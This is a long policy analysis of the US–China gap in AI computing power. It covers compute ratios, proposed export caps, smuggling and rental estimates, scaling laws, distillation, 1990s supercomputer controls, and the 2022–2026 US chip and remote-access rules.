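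This example assumes a generous figure for China's production. If Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, the ratio will tend to widen when China can't import chips, and imports will affect it more than Chinese production will in the next few years. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the January 2026 rules would have allowed sales of up to two million H200s to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so that would have been about as much compute as China had in total. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sales have not reached that scale. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reported in December 2026 that Nvidia said in its latest results it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

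When total compute is growing steadily, a ratio can also be converted into a delay:

delay in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the American stock of computing power grows at the same rate, a 10-to-1 lead means China now has what the United States had two and a half years ago. At 5 to 1, the lag is about 21 months, so halving the ratio shortens it by about nine months, the time the American stock takes to double. This is a lag in owning chips, not necessarily in building good models.

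Under a fixed ratio, China's compute can keep growing as fast as America's, reaching any given level two and a half years later. That may be acceptable to someone who wants the United States always to have more AI research, customers and diplomatic influence than China, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears what China could do with a particular amount of compute, however much the United States has by then.

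### Moolenaar's rule

In another letter to Lutnick in August 2025, Moolenaar proposed turning the ratio into formal limits (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). The Commerce Department would cap China's total compute, including domestic production and imports, at 10% of America's. It would also let American companies sell only chips that were at most slightly better than the best China could make on a commercial scale. If China exceeded the 10% cap, sales would stop, and they could resume once the United States had regained a large enough lead.

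The quality limit lets American companies sell better chips when Huawei develops a better one, but the quantity limit makes them sell fewer when Huawei makes more, because Huawei's chips use up part of the 10%. The rule was meant partly to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American hardware, yet it would shut out American sellers as Huawei expanded. Moolenaar was willing to accept this because another goal of the letter was an "ever-widening gap" in compute, which sounds more like Sullivan's policy than like a fixed ratio.

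In April 2026 Moolenaar put a stricter version into a House of Representatives bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It lowers the limit to 5%, or 20 to 1, and officials would normally refuse licences for exports beyond that. No exported chip could exceed 110% of the performance of the best Chinese one, and a Chinese chip would count only if its makers produced enough to meet a quarter of demand in China and the other listed countries. The Chinese chip would also have to come from a factory in China, which would exclude much of Huawei's past output, including 910Cs that contained processors from TSMC. If no Chinese chip qualified, officials would refuse all sales.

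The bill's definitions make the 5% limit stricter than it looks. Officials would count hardware in China and the other listed countries, hardware that those countries' companies own abroad, and foreign hardware that the companies can legally use over the internet. Read literally, the last category could include a cloud provider's chips even while other customers are using them. For the United States, officials would count only hardware that is in the country and meant for use there, which would exclude an American company's data centre in Norway.

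Whether exports would be allowed also depends on which estimate is used. By Epoch AI's figures for location, China has about 14% as much compute as the United States, which is over both the 10% limit in Moolenaar's original proposal and the 5% limit in the bill. By its figures for ownership, China has about 7% as much as the five big American companies alone, which would allow some exports under the proposal but none under the bill. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a more permissive target of 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow substantial sales if the current ratio is 10 to 1 but none if it is 7 to 1. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but the SCALE Act was not among them.

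### Counting China's chips

To apply any such rule, analysts would have to estimate how many chips China already has, how many it makes, how many it imports legally or illegally, and how soon they wear out. They disagree even about recent production at Huawei, China's best-known chip designer. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put the figure at about 800,000, and Epoch AI later reached the same number.

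Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as Huawei's production. According to Moolenaar, the 200,000 covered chips Huawei could make without foreign help, whereas Epoch AI's total included many made from stockpiled or smuggled parts. By December 2025, some officials in the same administration were citing estimates that Huawei would make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. If all the disputed 600,000 chips from 2025 were 910Cs, they would have about as much computing power as 450,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of China's stock.

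Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Epoch AI started with court cases and news investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted. It then guessed what share of smuggling comes to light, choosing 25% as a likely value, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allowing for anything from 10% to 80%. Separately, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by how much each might sell. The two methods gave overlapping results, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but both rely partly on the same reporting. The combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That range alone would put the five American companies' lead anywhere from about 11 to 1 down to less than 6 to 1.

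Large data centres are easier to find, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. CSIS suggests that China could hide a big cluster's electricity use at an aluminium smelter or near a large dam. It expects China to conceal weaknesses as well as strengths, so analysts can't correct for secrecy simply by raising every estimate.

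Moolenaar proposed an annual assessment by US intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies are poorly suited to tracking commercial chip supply, and that a mistake in an annual figure would affect a whole year of licences. They propose also using industry data and deciding in advance whether to risk overestimating or underestimating China's stock. If officials overestimate it, American companies lose a year of sales and perhaps some customers for good. If officials underestimate it, they may approve chips that stay in use for years after the estimate is corrected. DeepSeek, for instance, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the controls tightened in 2023.

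## Whether more compute produces better AI

If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, China is about two and a half years behind in chips. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average. The lag in models is shorter partly because of the mathematics of training and partly because Chinese developers learn from American models.

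### Scaling laws

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates the loss to the compute used. A common form is

loss = E + A ÷ C^a

where C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and A and a are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. The formula assumes that the developer increases the model's size and the amount of text together.

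Because the exponent a is small, lowering the loss takes large increases in compute. If ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by 10%, a hundred times as much cuts it by 19% and a thousand times as much by 27%. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. The advantage of having more compute therefore depends on the ratio between two developers' compute budgets, and even a large ratio lowers the loss only modestly.

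A modest improvement can still matter a lot. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of models that struggle to write coherent sentences until more compute makes them good enough at writing to power a chatbot. Loss falls smoothly as compute increases, but some abilities appear over a small range of compute.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining. The next stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but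 scores 137, less than o1.

Developers have moved their compute accordingly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute was 67% in early 2024 and would be 7% by late 2026, while the share of later training stages would rise from 5% to 55%. The original scaling laws barely cover those later stages, though the stages clearly use a lot of chips.

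### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that first took 36 units of compute would take six a year later and one after two years.

To get this figure, they first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

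capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave them an estimate of k, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

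The three families gave quite different values of k, so the plausible annual gain ranges from none to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that a new technique saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which is doubtful.

Taken at face value, these numbers explain much of the puzzle about China. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms would have added about 0.3 of that with no extra compute, and a 4.5-fold annual increase in training compute would provide roughly the rest. Having ten times as much compute as a rival adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about eight months of progress. The values of k from the individual Llama families give between six and ten months. A follower can reach the leader's earlier capability with fewer chips than the leader needed, because algorithms have improved in the meantime.

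On the same figures, cutting the compute ratio from 10:1 to 5:1 shortens the leader's lead by about two and a half months. That assumes both countries have equally good algorithms and that their best developers get the same share of the national compute, neither of which is quite true.

Kaplan went further in December 2026 and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic's training budgets support this. ITHome reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ in 2023, so the increase was less than tenfold and would account for at most about eight months of progress in more than three years. OpenAI's record is similar until late 2025. Its pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity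 As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all the gains came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

But Kaplan also thinks that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the final training run uses only a small part of a developer's chips. Developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), even at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far fewer chips. If researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, then many of the gains that Ho and colleagues' method counts as algorithmic depend on compute, though nobody has measured how many. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in stressing the value of compute for research. But Kaplan's first statement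 weakens the simplest argument for those controls, that whoever can afford the biggest training run gets the best model.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training helps both followers and leaders. A given capability takes less money to reproduce every year, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. They use the term *performance effect* for the better model that a given budget buys every year, including for the developer with the largest budget.

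Take a leader with 100 units of compute, a follower with 10, and a capability that needs 200 units today. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and neither buys more chips, the leader reaches the capability in about five months and the follower in 20. By then the leader's 100 units go as far as 2,000 would have at the start, so it has moved on to something better. (If both also bought more chips each year, the follower would arrive sooner.)

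Which effect matters more depends on the task. Where performance has a ceiling, the access effect matters more, because the leader cannot improve beyond it. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and some face recognition systems make only one error in a thousand. An American lead in compute does little to limit Chinese surveillance that relies on face recognition of that quality.

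The performance effect matters more where a small advantage decides the result. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples, and hacking a well-defended network is probably similar. The effect also matters when a new ability appears only above some threshold, since the largest developers then have it to themselves for a while.

Some dangers arise once models reach a fixed level of skill, and they are hard to defend against even with a better model. If a moderately capable model can help design a toxic agent, a better model may still not find a cure. A lead in compute then gives the leader time to prepare but does not prevent the danger from spreading.

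Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumption that everyone benefits equally from new techniques. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and such secrecy slows the access effect. Some techniques also work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves only about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would gain less from this method, even if it were published.

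### The gap in months

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking gap with the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap would be more useful to a government, but estimating it requires forecasting chips, talent and much else.

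Epoch AI's index, built with Ho and colleagues' method, gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 145 in December 2025, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute of open-weight Chinese models with earlier closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* includes a later comparison by Epoch AI.

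| Estimate by | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models over time | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute (NDTV) | Open-weight Chinese models and closed frontier models | 6–10 months for most of 2025, 4–7 months in mid-2026 |
| Mozilla (Tom's Hardware) | Open and closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI (Tom's Hardware) | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |

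Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, includes those from any country in its figure, though the best are mostly Chinese. All four estimates probably make China look closer than it is, because American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

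Single leaderboards are less reliable. On Arena, the difference between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, War on the Rocks reported. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later took first place on Arena's coding list. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model was three points behind the leader in September 2026. Later that autumn, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, with 47 to the leader's 65. New American models had come out in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests.

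The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and widened again towards the end of the year. Tom's Hardware suggested it could reach nine months. Even a nine-month gap would be close to what Ho and colleagues' figures imply for a tenfold difference in compute.

### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

The best-known evidence against the importance of compute is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, R1 rivalled the best American models, and DeepSeek's claim to have trained it for about $6 million helped cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was were overstated, but still estimates that training it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth as many as OpenAI's o1.

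OpenAI had previewed o1 only about four months earlier. Four months of progress at sixfold a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8, far less than the estimated tenfold difference. The estimate for o1 is speculative, so the real difference may have been smaller. DeepSeek's engineers were also unusually good at saving compute, and they knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length would work. Other developers also released reasoning models within months. A developer with few chips can save a lot of compute by skipping experiments that others have already run.

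Chinese developers have kept finding ways to use fewer computing resources. Chan describes a DeepSeek method, which Zhipu has adopted, that reduces the work of relating each word in a long text to all the others. Chan also describes a Moonshot model that stores its weights as 4-bit numbers. American developers look for similar efficiencies, though with less urgency.

People in the Chinese industry still describe a chip shortage. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening". His admission is more persuasive than an optimistic forecast would be, because company leaders normally have reasons to sound confident. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that, according to a former ByteDance researcher, a lack of chips and good data led some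 developers to copy Claude's answers instead of building their own infrastructure. DeepSeek is trying to reduce its dependence on American hardware by adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers to large numbers of questions. This saves the most compute when the stronger model acquired its skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model may fail many times before it finds a useful solution. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its own best model to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

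Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models in violation of the owners' terms of service. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that early in 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months.

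It is uncertain how far distillation shortens the gap. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer match a wide range of capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The savings on a single benchmark can be far larger, so they are a poor guide to the savings across many capabilities. The size of the model being trained also limits the gains. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A Chinese developer that wants strong reasoning across many tasks probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

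The Institute for Progress reached a similar answer using a different method, ChinaTalk reports. It estimated that the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Past trends suggest this should produce a lead of about 13 months, and the institute thinks Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months through distillation. Since 16 is four times four, recovering half the lead is equivalent to quadrupling their compute. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

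The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the steady lag as a sign that Chinese developers wait for an American release, distil it and publish the result a few months later. That is possible, but a steady ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag. Chan accepts that the distillation is serious but thinks it can't fully explain China's progress, because American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese developers' papers.

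A better test of distillation's importance may be under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass collection, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers obtain. If the gap widens in 2027, distillation will look more important. But the evidence will be hard to interpret, because the US government restricted remote access to chips at about the same time. The defences are also weaker in programming, where users can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them.

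Distillation doesn't help a follower overtake the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. The ban was reportedly in part to avoid trouble with the White House, but the Chinese outlet LatePost also paraphrased him as saying that the method could close the gap, though it would make it hard to surpass Claude. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it kept imitating.

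### Whether the focus on chips is outdated

The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that American policy rests on an outdated idea of AI. In the Cold War, computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, so restricting semiconductors restricted computing. Now developers can also improve models with better algorithms, better designs and cheaper ways of running them. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's success, for example, to artificial training data and careful use of memory rather than the most advanced chips. It adds that smuggling undermines the controls and that smaller models become more valuable as businesses adopt them.

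Chatham House is right that chips alone do not determine who has good AI. Chip controls have not kept China years behind in capability. But more efficient techniques do not remove the advantage of having more compute, because American developers can use most of them too. If both sides need one-sixth as much compute for a given result, a tenfold advantage in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute will find new techniques faster, since testing ideas at scale takes a lot of chips. Much of the most important work, including the Transformer design behind modern language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

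Chip shortages also affect who does the research. Qian writes that Chinese companies struggle to recruit researchers from the United States partly because they pay much less and can offer less freedom to try new ideas. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Talent is therefore hard to treat as a substitute for compute, because researchers tend to go where chips are available.

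Compute also limits how many users a company can serve. Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but they take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running the model uses at least 64 AI chips. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Demand and access to foreign markets explain part of that difference, so it doesn't measure the chip shortage. Better algorithms let a company serve more people with each chip, but when a Chinese developer publishes one, OpenAI can apply it to a much larger stock of chips.

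## Whether compute can be withheld from a rival

A tenfold lead in compute may put a country's best models only about eight months ahead, but it also lets that country run them for far more people. To keep such a lead, the US government has to prevent China from getting chips or using them remotely. It tried to restrict supercomputers in a similar way in the 1990s and had to keep loosening the limits.

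### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

In the 1980s the world had only a few supercomputers, nearly all from American and Japanese companies. The US and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to other countries, to keep the machines out of weapons programmes. US rules measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and from 1992 exporters needed a licence for anything above 195 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how quickly ordinary computers exceeded that limit.

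The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of whether the controls still made sense. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tested the three premises on which they rested:

1. Some uses that matter to national security need high-performance computers.
2. A country of concern has the ability and the will to pursue those uses.
3. There is a level of performance above which a government can police sales.

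The third premise sets a lower limit on the threshold, because a manufacturer can track a few hundred large machines that it installs and services itself, but not workstations that dealers sell by the thousand. The first premise sets an upper limit, because a threshold above what weapons designers need does not hinder them. A control makes sense only while the lower limit is below the upper one.

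Clusters of cheap computers made it much harder to withhold computing power through export controls. By the 1990s companies commonly linked ordinary computers to split a large calculation and work on the parts at the same time. A buyer who could not get a licence for one powerful machine could buy many weaker ones. In 1999 the Cox Committee, a US House committee investigating technology transfers to China, reported that Chinese users were doing this. The US government kept raising the performance threshold for licences so that companies would not need them to export widely available machines.

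| Decision | Threshold in MTOPS | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Most foreign buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Most foreign buyers |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia, India, Pakistan and some other countries (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in these countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in these countries |
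| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in these countries |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year on average. The last increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular type of server with 32 of the chips reached 190,000 MTOPS. In 2004 a new desktop computer reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold.

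Policing the machines after sale was also hard. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov. The United States wanted them back, but after two years of talks Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. US officials recovered a Sun computer from a Chinese military institute in 1997. But China allowed no inspections until 1998, and by January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700, including some for computers no longer advanced enough to control.

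President Clinton said in January 2001 that the controls should end because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them. A law from the 1990s kept them in place, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

### The same test for AI chips

Some uses of AI chips fail the first premise. A few servers are enough for password cracking or a modest simulation, but training a frontier model or serving hundreds of millions of people takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. The second premise is easy to accept for China. Only two of the 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built on their own by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), so demand for American chips was clearly strong.

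The difficult question is whether governments can police the sales. They have one big advantage over officials in the 1990s, who could not stop buyers from building clusters out of ordinary office processors. An AI cluster needs specialised chips that few companies design and that mostly come from one foundry, so a government can control the parts as well as the finished machine.

But AI chips are small and number in the millions. Smugglers can hide a server more easily than a 1980s supercomputer, and a few thousand missing chips are hard to notice in total sales. A limit on each chip's performance also still lets buyers cluster weaker ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally obtained about 1.5 million H20s, each far weaker than an H100. Clustering, which gradually weakened the old controls, still works, though it costs more when every component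 has to be an AI chip.

### How the rules developed from 2022 to 2025

Before October 2022, the US government mostly restricted sales to particular Chinese companies and military users. Any other company in China could buy Nvidia's best chips and resell them, or use them to train models that the military later adopted. The October 2022 rule closed that gap by requiring licences for advanced chips going anywhere in China. It also covered chipmaking machines and help from Americans to advanced chip factories in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that these factories would otherwise have been another source of the same chips.

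The rule's technical limits applied only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. So Nvidia slowed the data links on the A100 and H100, left the arithmetic almost unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in roughly a year. Together, those chips were equivalent to 155,000 H100s, about two and a half times the compute of all the A100s that China had probably bought in the two years before the controls.

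In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the link-speed test with limits on total processing performance and performance density, which covered both the A800 and the H800. To stop Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries or third countries, it also extended the licence requirement to many more destinations and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its arithmetic is slow but its memory is fast, so ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Nvidia could sell it to Chinese companies without a licence until April 2025.

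The tighter rule also made smuggling more profitable. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources had described big H100 operations by early 2024. By the middle of that year, reporters from The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with at least one completed deal worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other servers.

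The next rule, in December 2024, dealt with chip production in China. Chinese chip designers could still buy high-bandwidth memory abroad, and Chinese factories could still buy many foreign machines. BIS restricted both and added more Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers to the Entity List. The rule also covered some machines made outside the United States if they, or the chips inside them, were made with American technology.

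American controls on chipmaking machines would achieve little if Dutch and Japanese companies took over the orders. The Dutch government had never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also began to require licences for some less advanced equipment. When BIS extended its controls over foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries. This arrangement avoided a confrontation between the United States and the two allies, but left them to decide on many of the sales.

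Members of Congress want to give allies less choice about adopting export controls. The MATCH Act would restrict advanced etching tools and deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type than EUV, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States applied its own to their companies. The bill would also restrict some Chinese chipmakers across all their factories to close a loophole. The existing rules apply plant by plant, so a chipmaker could order a machine for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one.

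### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

By January 2025 Chinese companies were getting a lot of compute without importing chips, by renting it from American cloud companies or using data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it was for Microsoft and Oracle, but much was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

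Most of these orders looked like ordinary business when judged one at a time, so the AI Diffusion Rule set limits by country. It placed no limit on 18 close allies and kept the ban on China and other arms-embargoed countries. All other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, were in a middle tier with a cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives that cap as 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip. A country could double its cap by aligning its export controls with US ones.

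The rule allowed several exceptions to the cap. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs did not count towards it, which would have spared most universities and hospitals. Trusted companies from middle-tier countries could apply for allowances of up to 320,000 chips over two years, according to *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* (Crouse, 2025). American cloud companies could build abroad if they kept most of their computing power in the United States or close allies. In effect, the rule would have made large foreign data centres conditional on security promises to Washington and favoured American companies as their operators.

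Nvidia and Oracle objected to the rule, as did several governments placed in its middle tier. Its cap would have restricted legitimate customers in Malaysia or Israel as well as those renting compute to China. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it still warned American companies not to let their chips be used to train Chinese models, but Chinese companies continued to rent compute abroad.

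### The rule on remote access

BIS had helped to create this gap by telling cloud companies for years that selling computing capacity fell outside export rules because the user received no goods, software or technology. The October 2023 rule barred unlicensed exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not specify that this included exports to a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to such an entity. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Commerce Department lawyers had concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority over such services.

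Under the rule of 19 November 2026, a chip's licence depends on who uses the chip. The limit of 12 million TPP applies to the total computing power that a data centre provides to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule goes by the nationality of a company's ultimate parent, so it covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company. It also covers an intermediary that rents the chips and trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

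The limit allows a peak rate equal to that of about 750 H100s. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 78 days, or about half a year if the chips ran at 40% of their peak. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than two years even at full speed. So a Chinese developer could train a fairly large model within the limit, but would struggle to keep up with frontier developers.

A customer could try to get more computing power by renting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. This applies the lesson of the 1990s clusters, but independent sites could still run separate experiments or answer separate users' questions.

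A data centre can also change its customers after the chips arrive. If it starts to give covered companies more than the permitted amount, it needs a licence itself. Operators that were already exceeding that amount when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies.

Under the exemption for recommender systems, ByteDance could presumably still rent chips to run TikTok's recommendations. The exemption requires reporting and excludes systems that contain generative models, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). That exclusion may become awkward as companies build language models into their recommendation software. An inspector also cannot tell from the hardware what a chip is being used for.

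Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer's purpose. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which gives them an advantage over local data-centre operators. Fedasiuk says that the four Asian countries had become hubs for smuggling chips or renting them to Chinese developers. For example, the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk finds Brazil's inclusion harder to explain, but points to its weak rules on disclosing who runs a company.

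The rule may not survive a court challenge in its present form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls it a "logical extension" of existing controls and says that large-scale rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules that claim, since companies had good reason to think the rentals were legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that officials thought they needed new powers. The requirement for new chip shipments is probably easier to defend in court than the requirement that existing data centres get a licence to keep serving their customers.

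### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. The main estimates differ widely and are in H100-equivalents unless stated otherwise.

| Source | What it estimates | Method | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Simulation based on reported cases | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
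| ChinaTalk | Compute smuggled by the end of 2025 | CNAS's figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled by the end of 2025 | Alleged diversions and black-market sales, adjusted for unseen cases | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Compute rented abroad | Known data centres and tenders, adjusted for unseen ones | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

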